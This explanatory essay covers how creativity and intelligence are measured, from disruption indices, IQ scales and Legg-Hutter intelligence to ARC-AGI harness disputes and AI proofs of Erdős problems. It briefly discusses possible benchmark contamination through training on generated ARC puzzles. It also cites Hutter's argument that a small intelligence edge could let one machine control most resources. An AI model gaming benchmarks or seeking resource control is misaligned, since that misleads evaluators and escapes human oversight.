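Citation counts don't distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate them with a *disruption index*. Of the later papers that cite a given paper or its sources, let a be the number that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the sources. Then

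D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite only its sources and 10 cite both, D is 0.5. A high score means that later researchers treat the paper as a fresh starting point.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), a preprint, found that disruption falls with every additional team member, although larger teams' work has slightly more impact on average. The gap in disruption between small and large teams is widest among the most influential work. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2019, covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. It found that most of the effect appeared as the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, which counts against the idea that small teams are more disruptive only because exceptional people prefer them.

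Critics say the index partly measures how many references a paper has. The more sources a paper cites, the more chances later authors have to cite one of them too, which lowers D. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about team size.

Two later papers defend the original finding. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports that the link between small teams and disruption survives adjustments for reference length, citation impact and historical period. It also shows that counting only the first five years of citations can reverse the result, because small teams' most disruptive work often takes a decade or more to gain recognition. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) uses Nobel Prize cases to argue that an alternative measure, which had favoured large teams,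 mistakes work that develops existing ideas for disruptive work. Wu co-wrote both papers and the original study, so the dispute still needs independent assessment. The two sides mainly disagree about what citation patterns reveal, and more papers won't settle that.

### When several people make the same discovery

Different people sometimes make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that it didn't depend on one particular genius. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton reported on 264 such discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers each, 51 had three, and two had nine.

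Merton thought that most discoveries made by one person would have been made by others too if publication hadn't stopped them. This is plausible, because scientists often drop a project when someone else publishes first. But it makes his view hard to refute, since a discovery made by one person could fit it as well as a discovery made by three.

He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that others also made, and observed that it took a considerable number of people to duplicate what Kelvin had done alone. By this account, other scientists can replace a genius, but it takes many of them.

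Dean Keith Simonton has argued that shared discoveries look like the result of chance. If many people try for each idea and each has a small chance of success, the number who succeed should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of triple to double discoveries is a third of the average number of discoverers per idea. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles imply an average of about 0.85. At that average, 43% of the ideas would have had no discoverer in the period, 36% would have had one and 21% would have had more. This rough calculation treats every idea as equally difficult, which can't be true, but it shows that many discoveries can be shared while many others are missed, including some that an additional genius might have found.

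### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, an American researcher on teams, and her colleagues tested whether groups have an equivalent of general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving visual puzzles and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation. That factor was only weakly related to the average or highest individual intelligence in the group, and more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

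Two papers in 2017 challenged this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three new studies and found that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while taking turns made no difference.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, then combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They again found a general factor, and in their analysis, how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. Such a large data set makes a general factor of some kind more likely, but how much individual ability contributes is still disputed. The tasks were also short exercises for small groups, unlike the years of work behind a major discovery.

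### Ten thousand tries at one problem

Human attempts at a problem are expensive and hard to keep independent. A language model can try the same problem thousands of times, choosing its words partly at random so that the tries differ. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one try is right. The models are now old, but the experiments show clearly what repetition can do.

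| Model | Task | One try | Many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) |
| Gemma-2B | Competition programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) |

On the software task, the best system of the time solved 43% of the problems with a single try. Five tries with DeepSeek's model fixed more faults than one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about a fifth as much. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competition programming problems in 10,000 tries, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

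Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of tries grew tenfold. This happens if the problems differ widely in difficulty. Suppose a model's chances of solving four problems on a single try are 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. By the formula, its expected coverage is 19% after 10 tries, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. On average, the model solves about one more problem with each tenfold increase in tries.

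Brown and colleagues also tested ways to pick out the right answers. On the mathematics problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from majority voting, or from a second model that scored the answers, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A test program or a proof checker can find rare right answers that voting misses, although these tools also make mistakes. On the programming task, the tests rejected some known correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems the researchers checked.

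### Does training add abilities or make existing ones likelier?

Companies now train models to solve problems in fewer tries. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many problems, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful responses more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. It compares how models did on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this training. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, on mathematics problems held back from training.

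| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single try, but the original model could solve more problems given enough tries. On a 30-problem set from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

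In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by luck, which weakens the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses, the number of tries used for this set, would include the right answer about 64% of the time. But luck can't explain the whole finding. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one valid argument for most of those problems. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and guesses rarely pass a set of program tests.

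It may explain part of it, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By that standard, a model with 32 billion parameters beat the base model it was trained from at every number of tries up to 1,024. That result depends on the accuracy of the automatic verifier that judged the reasoning.

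Other replies report problems that only the trained model could solve. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 tries, while its trained version solved about 10% of those with two turns. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a maze on each try would fail 512 times in a row about 60% of the time, so one unsolved maze would prove little, but failure on all the harder mazes is better evidence.

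The result also depends on the problems and the training. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved AIME results at every number of tries up to 1,024, but on an easier set of problems, the trained model did worse than the original when both had many tries. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and that longer training can widen it again.

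*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the narrowing with the formula for repeated attempts. Training usually gives a model eight tries at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per try is 1 in 8, so the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise that chance, but it does make the model's answers more alike, which can stop the model from solving other problems within 256 tries. The researchers found that during ordinary training the model became able to solve some problems it had originally failed 256 times, but stopped being able to solve a larger number.

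They then concentrated training on problems the model had rarely or never solved. Within 256 tries, the original model solved 16 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (53.3%) and the newly trained model solved 19 (63.3%). On their other three problem sets the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points, and they tested only models with about seven billion parameters. Given the replies, it is hard to maintain that this kind of training never adds anything, but the measured additions are small compared with the improvement on a single try.

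Whether an ability is new also depends on how many tries one allows. A model that gives every possible text some chance would eventually produce every proof, much as Ashby's air molecules spell out trigonometry, but nobody would say it has an ability that takes 10³⁰ tries to appear. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in ten, people would ordinarily say the model has learned to solve it.

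Right-or-wrong marks are a slow way to learn something that difficult. As in Ashby's blind search, each failure carries almost no information, and a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would almost never see a success to learn from. Yue and colleagues found that a small model could solve a wider range of problems after *distillation*, which means learning from the full written solutions of a stronger model. Those solutions show the small model how to reach answers it might never have found itself, but the stronger model had to find them first.

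## What do measures of intelligence and capability measure?

A model that solves a tenth of a set of problems in one try may solve most of them in 256 tries, so its score means little unless you know the conditions of the test. Human intelligence scores also depend heavily on how the testers built the scale.

### Why nobody can double an IQ

Early intelligence tests gave each child a mental age. If an eight-year-old did as well as the average ten-year-old, testers divided 10 by 8, multiplied by 100 and reported an IQ of 125. This didn't work for adults, because the average 60-year-old doesn't do twice as well as the average 30-year-old. In 1939 the American psychologist David Wechsler replaced this ratio with a rank. Test publishers now rank the raw scores of a large sample of people of similar age and convert each rank to the matching value on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard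 deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample gets 115.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

If someone tested all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195, so the population has never been large enough for a score of 200 to mean anything. Real samples are far smaller. The top scorer in a sample of 2,000 would have an IQ of about 149, and publishers can assign higher scores only by extending the curve past everyone they tested.

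IQ is based on rank, so it doesn't measure how far apart two people are in ability. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. If everyone became twice as good at solving problems tomorrow, their ranks would stay the same, and so would their IQs. James Flynn showed in 1984 that Americans' raw scores had risen by the equivalent of about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, but the average IQ stayed at 100 because publishers reset the scale with each new sample.

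Ashby's "I.Q. of a million" has this problem. He arrived at the number by analogy in the 1956 article that opens *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. Ashby wrote that a workman had a thousand horsepower available, though his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. Amplifying an IQ of 100 by the same ratio, 10,000, would give an IQ of a million. On the bell curve, only about one person in 10^965,000,000 would score that high. On the older scale for children, a ten-year-old with that IQ would perform like an average person aged 100,000.

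Ashby's idea makes more sense when selection is measured in bits, which can be multiplied. Finding a number in a directory of 50,000 is a 15.6-bit selection. Ten thousand times that is 156,000 bits, enough to pick out a particular text of about nine pages.

He also cited Wechsler's results, with few IQs above 150 and none above 200, as evidence that human intellect is as limited as human muscle. It probably is limited, but the scarcity of high scores doesn't show that. Wechsler's method would have produced the same distribution of scores even if the most able person in the sample were a thousand times better at hard problems than the next.

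### What a time limit adds

In the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, two of the ten core subtests measure little except speed. In one, people have two minutes to copy as many symbols as they can, using a key that pairs each symbol with a digit. Almost anyone could do this perfectly with enough time. The subtest measures how quickly someone can do simple work accurately, an ability that is useful in many jobs and often declines with age while vocabulary holds up.

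Psychologists distinguish such speed tests from power tests, which have harder questions and ample time. A test with hard questions and a time limit measures both speed and the ability to solve hard problems. Suppose Ann and Ben have 20 minutes for 60 questions. Ann takes 30 seconds over each one and gets them all right, but reaches only the 40th. Ben takes 20 seconds over each and finishes, but gets the 20 hardest wrong. Both score 40. Without the limit, Ann would have scored 60 and Ben would still have scored 40. Faster people tend to score higher on untimed tests too, but a single timed score can't distinguish a slow, accurate person from a faster one who gets the hardest questions wrong.

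Machines make the confusion worse, since a computer could finish the symbol-copying test in a fraction of a second without being able to solve any hard problem. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, observes that IQ testers assume the test-taker isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs for number sequences, shapes and analogies. A computer could be just such a collection, and it might get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

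### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. An environment μ is a set of rules that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit.

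An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in a 10-bit environment adds 0.9 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00088, to its score. A perfect result in a 20-bit environment adds only about 0.00000095. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue would fail in almost all the simpler ones.

A weighting of this kind is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and the sum has to be finite. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The choice matters because a different weighting would rank some agents differently.

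The score cannot exceed 1 because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Even AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with the highest possible score, falls short of 1 because some environments require conflicting actions. If one environment rewards only agents that first go left and another rewards only agents that first go right, no agent can succeed in both without knowing which one it is in.

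### Does a maximum rule out an intelligence explosion?

Hutter doubts that a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose successive chess programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect play. The gains get smaller each time. But if each score I is converted to 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, on a scale with no upper limit. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, so he doesn't rely on this conversion.

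Hutter's better argument is that a tiny advantage may decide who wins. A player who wins 51% of games against a rival, with no draws, has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 games. Among very advanced machines, a difference too small to notice on the Υ scale might decide which one controls most of the resources. Hutter himself compares this to sports in which a split second separates the winner from everyone else, though he admits that the analogy is weak. People may also be so far below the maximum that machines could greatly surpass us without coming close to it.

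*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also argues that an intelligence explosion might level off well below the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions could stop at different levels. The maximum of Υ therefore gives little idea of how capable real machines will become.

### Leaving out the cost of computing

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also wouldn't rank a rat with human abilities above a human because its brain is smaller.

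Computing power alone is a poor measure of intelligence. In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, Smith (2006) estimated that a 2005 computer chip could perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ bit operations per second, slightly more than his highest estimate for the human brain. But computers of the time couldn't recognise everyday objects as well as people.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence doesn't account for computation, so it can't test Ashby's processing limit. It gives the top score to AIXI, which nobody can build, and it would give Block's enormous table of replies the same score as a thinker who behaved the same way. It does partly reflect how much data an agent needs, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

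Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", and that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI itself behave very badly.

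*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. If a genius differs from other capable people mainly on complicated problems, the difference may barely affect the score.

### Chollet's alternative

The French AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is only the output of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them to the new tasks. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless she already knew a similar game.

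Built-in knowledge of an environment can raise an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet wants to control for such knowledge, because designers who can supply unlimited knowledge or training data can give a system almost any skill without enabling it to cope with anything new.

This resembles Ashby's view that an intelligent machine processes information efficiently, and has the same difficulty, since nobody can measure how much knowledge a person has inherited. Chollet's practical answer is to compare people and machines on tasks that require only basic knowledge nearly everyone has. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning. That doubt seems reasonable, since an elderly mathematician may learn new skills slowly and still understand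 her subject better than anyone else.

### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, to put his definition into practice. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second, released in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

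Practice may account for much of those scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains how a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the correct colours while solving a puzzle written only in numbers, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or explained which number stood for which colour. This suggests that the model had trained on similar puzzles, but it doesn't show how much the training helped.

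The third version replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. The score for each level compares the number of actions the player takes with a baseline from people who tested the game. The ratio is squared, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

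*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that, under these rules, a system can reason for any length of time between actions without penalty. In Ashby's terms, the score penalizes intake but not processing.

### What more money buys

ARC Prize therefore reports what each run costs as well as the score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, includes prices for several systems:

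| Model | First version: score and cost per puzzle | Second version: score and cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7%, $0.17 | 33.6%, $0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5%, $11.64 | 54.2%, $15.72 |

GPT-5.2 Pro cost about 68 times as much as Gemini in both cases. It scored less than 6 percentage points higher on the easier puzzles and more than 20 points higher on the harder ones. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending. On the first version, the survey found steeply diminishing returns above $2 per puzzle.

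Competitions avoid the problem by fixing the budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a contest that allowed $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The November 2026 paper on spatial intuition likewise separates systems that had nine hours on one graphics processor, with no internet connection, from commercial models with no such limit. If a company can spend freely on longer reasoning or repeated sampling, its score isn't directly comparable with scores achieved on a fixed budget.

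### Two scores for one model on one day

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with another, called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

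| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
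| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, the best run was also the cheapest, perhaps because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out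 company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both sides have a point. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, and that would not be a fair test of her intelligence. But every company can design its own memory aids, so the only way to compare the models alone is to use a common harness. Scores from the two setups are not comparable, yet some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake.

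The human figures depend just as much on the method. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true, because the score penalises extra moves and unfinished levels. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but estimates that the energy the brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000.

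### Long tasks and combined scores

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

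Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and half of one-hour tasks. Making the tasks five times longer cuts its odds of success from 4:1 to 1:1, so the curve would put them at 1:4, or a 20% chance, on five-hour tasks. The model's horizon is an hour for someone who can accept failure half the time, but only 12 minutes for someone who needs 80% reliability. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues found gaps of roughly this size when they introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

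METR's measure is based on how long tasks take people, so an hour of routine debugging counts the same as an hour in which someone has a new idea. The measure also stops working once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks in the set, because METR then has to extrapolate beyond its data, as IQ publishers do for very high scores.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, both fitted to the benchmark results. Epoch can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. As with IQ, the zero and the size of each point are conventions, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Unlike IQ, the index doesn't rank models within a population, so all their scores can rise together.

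Psychologists justify a single score for people with the finding that those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. A single score for AI needs similar evidence, and it will hide any large gap between a model's best and worst subjects. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on another combined measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in late October 2026 with a score of 59. A different mix of tests might have put another model first.

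### Originality, depth and the choice of problem

All these tests start with a problem that someone else chose and a way to tell whether the answer is right. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter note that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. A test-taker who writes 58 gets no credit, which is usually fair, because 10 is the simpler answer. But marking against an answer key can't distinguish a mistake from an original idea the examiner hadn't thought of.

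ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing originality, since players have to discover the goal themselves. But its designers chose the goal and made sure people could reach it. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, and it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. It doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Astra's notes offer some evidence of understanding. In them, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, the effects of each control and the order of its planned moves. This fits Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression. But the games reward only winning moves. To measure how deeply Astra understood a game, a tester would also have to change the rules and ask Astra what would happen.

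The ability to choose a good problem is even harder to test. Two physicists with identical scores might spend the next ten years on different questions, where one leads to a new theory and the other leads nowhere. An examiner could not grade their choices at the start without already knowing which question would matter.

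## Have AI systems made discoveries of the kind credited to genius?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has asked why language models, which he said had memorised "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge", hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much memorised would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the question and adds that Patel still hadn't heard a good answer.

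Ashby distinguished between receiving information and processing it. A language model receives far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it can't be held back by a shortage of reading. The cause must be how the model processes the text or how people use the model.

### Why so much knowledge led to so few discoveries

The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted Patel's question, joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure.

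The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a more detailed answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A model stops learning when its training ends, and it computes only when someone sends it a prompt, whereas a researcher's mind keeps returning to old problems when idle. Gwern proposed a loop that picks two stored facts at random, asks a model for a connection between them, and has a second model discard the uninteresting connections. The few that remain would become training data for later models. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, so trying each pair once, at a tenth of a cent per pair, would cost $500 million. Like Ashby, Gwern treats ideas as easy to generate and selecting the good ones as the hard part.

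Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks that models lacked scaffolding, meaning software that feeds them useful data and acts on their replies.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that the field was producing "overly compliant helpers" that only fill in the blanks between known facts, according to Slashdot. He argued that a machine capable of real breakthroughs would have to doubt its own training data and ask questions nobody expected. His example was Einstein, who questioned what his teachers took for granted.

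If Cowen or Goedecke was right, existing models should make discoveries as soon as people ask them good questions and build better software around them. If Wolf was right, models might solve very hard problems, but their solutions should use only ideas people already have.

### Asking the right question

An early claim of success was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, pointed out that it had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about.

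In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased Astra model had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. The text the model generated for all ten cost an estimated $2,000, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. OpenAI also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

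Older models could already have solved at least one of the ten problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved it in ordinary chats when asked. This supports Cowen's joke, but the people who asked already knew from Astra's success that a machine could solve the problem. Picking one promising problem out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, and it can save a lot of wasted effort.

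OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticizes the company for not disclosing how many, or what the failures cost. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, makes the same criticism of most evidence in this area in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), but he points to an exception called First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but never published. Expert referees accepted at least one AI solution to seven of them, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

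### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Bloom and the research group Epoch AI then set up a test that would count every failure. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, nearly all of them Erdős problems, that were open in August 2026. He judged that an answer to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. It could use an offline library of papers but not the internet.

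According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Astra raised its total to five in less systematic attempts with larger budgets.

| Problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose sums are all different | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
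| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. It solved two problems on every attempt but never solved most of the rest, so a few more attempts by the same model would probably have added little. But the test may understate what Astra can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money translating it into Lean.

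The scores went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by people or machines, as of 29 October. Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A tally like this can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget.

Problem 1 was probably the oldest open question Erdős left, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling each time gives a half, and mathematicians had got the fraction down to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes.

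Problem 548, from 1962, concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. The conjecture says that a network with n points contains every tree with k points if it has more than

(k − 2)n/2 links.

For a tree of three points in a line, that means more than n/2 links. With exactly n/2 links, the points could all be in separate pairs, but any additional link would give some point two neighbours.

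Astra's proof is a counting argument. It arranges a network's points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the points linked to the first one. If the network has n points and m links, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows, step by step for larger and larger trees, that the total can't exceed (k − 2)n! if the network lacks some tree with k points. So m is at most (k − 2)n/2, as the conjecture states.

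Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof "surprisingly short and elegant" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Specialists had missed it for over sixty years, and people usually credit insight for a short argument that everyone else overlooked. Blind search can't explain the proof, so Astra must have been good at choosing which steps to try. It also can't have recalled a finished proof, since none was known to exist. On problem 126, Astra's four successes appear to include three different arguments.

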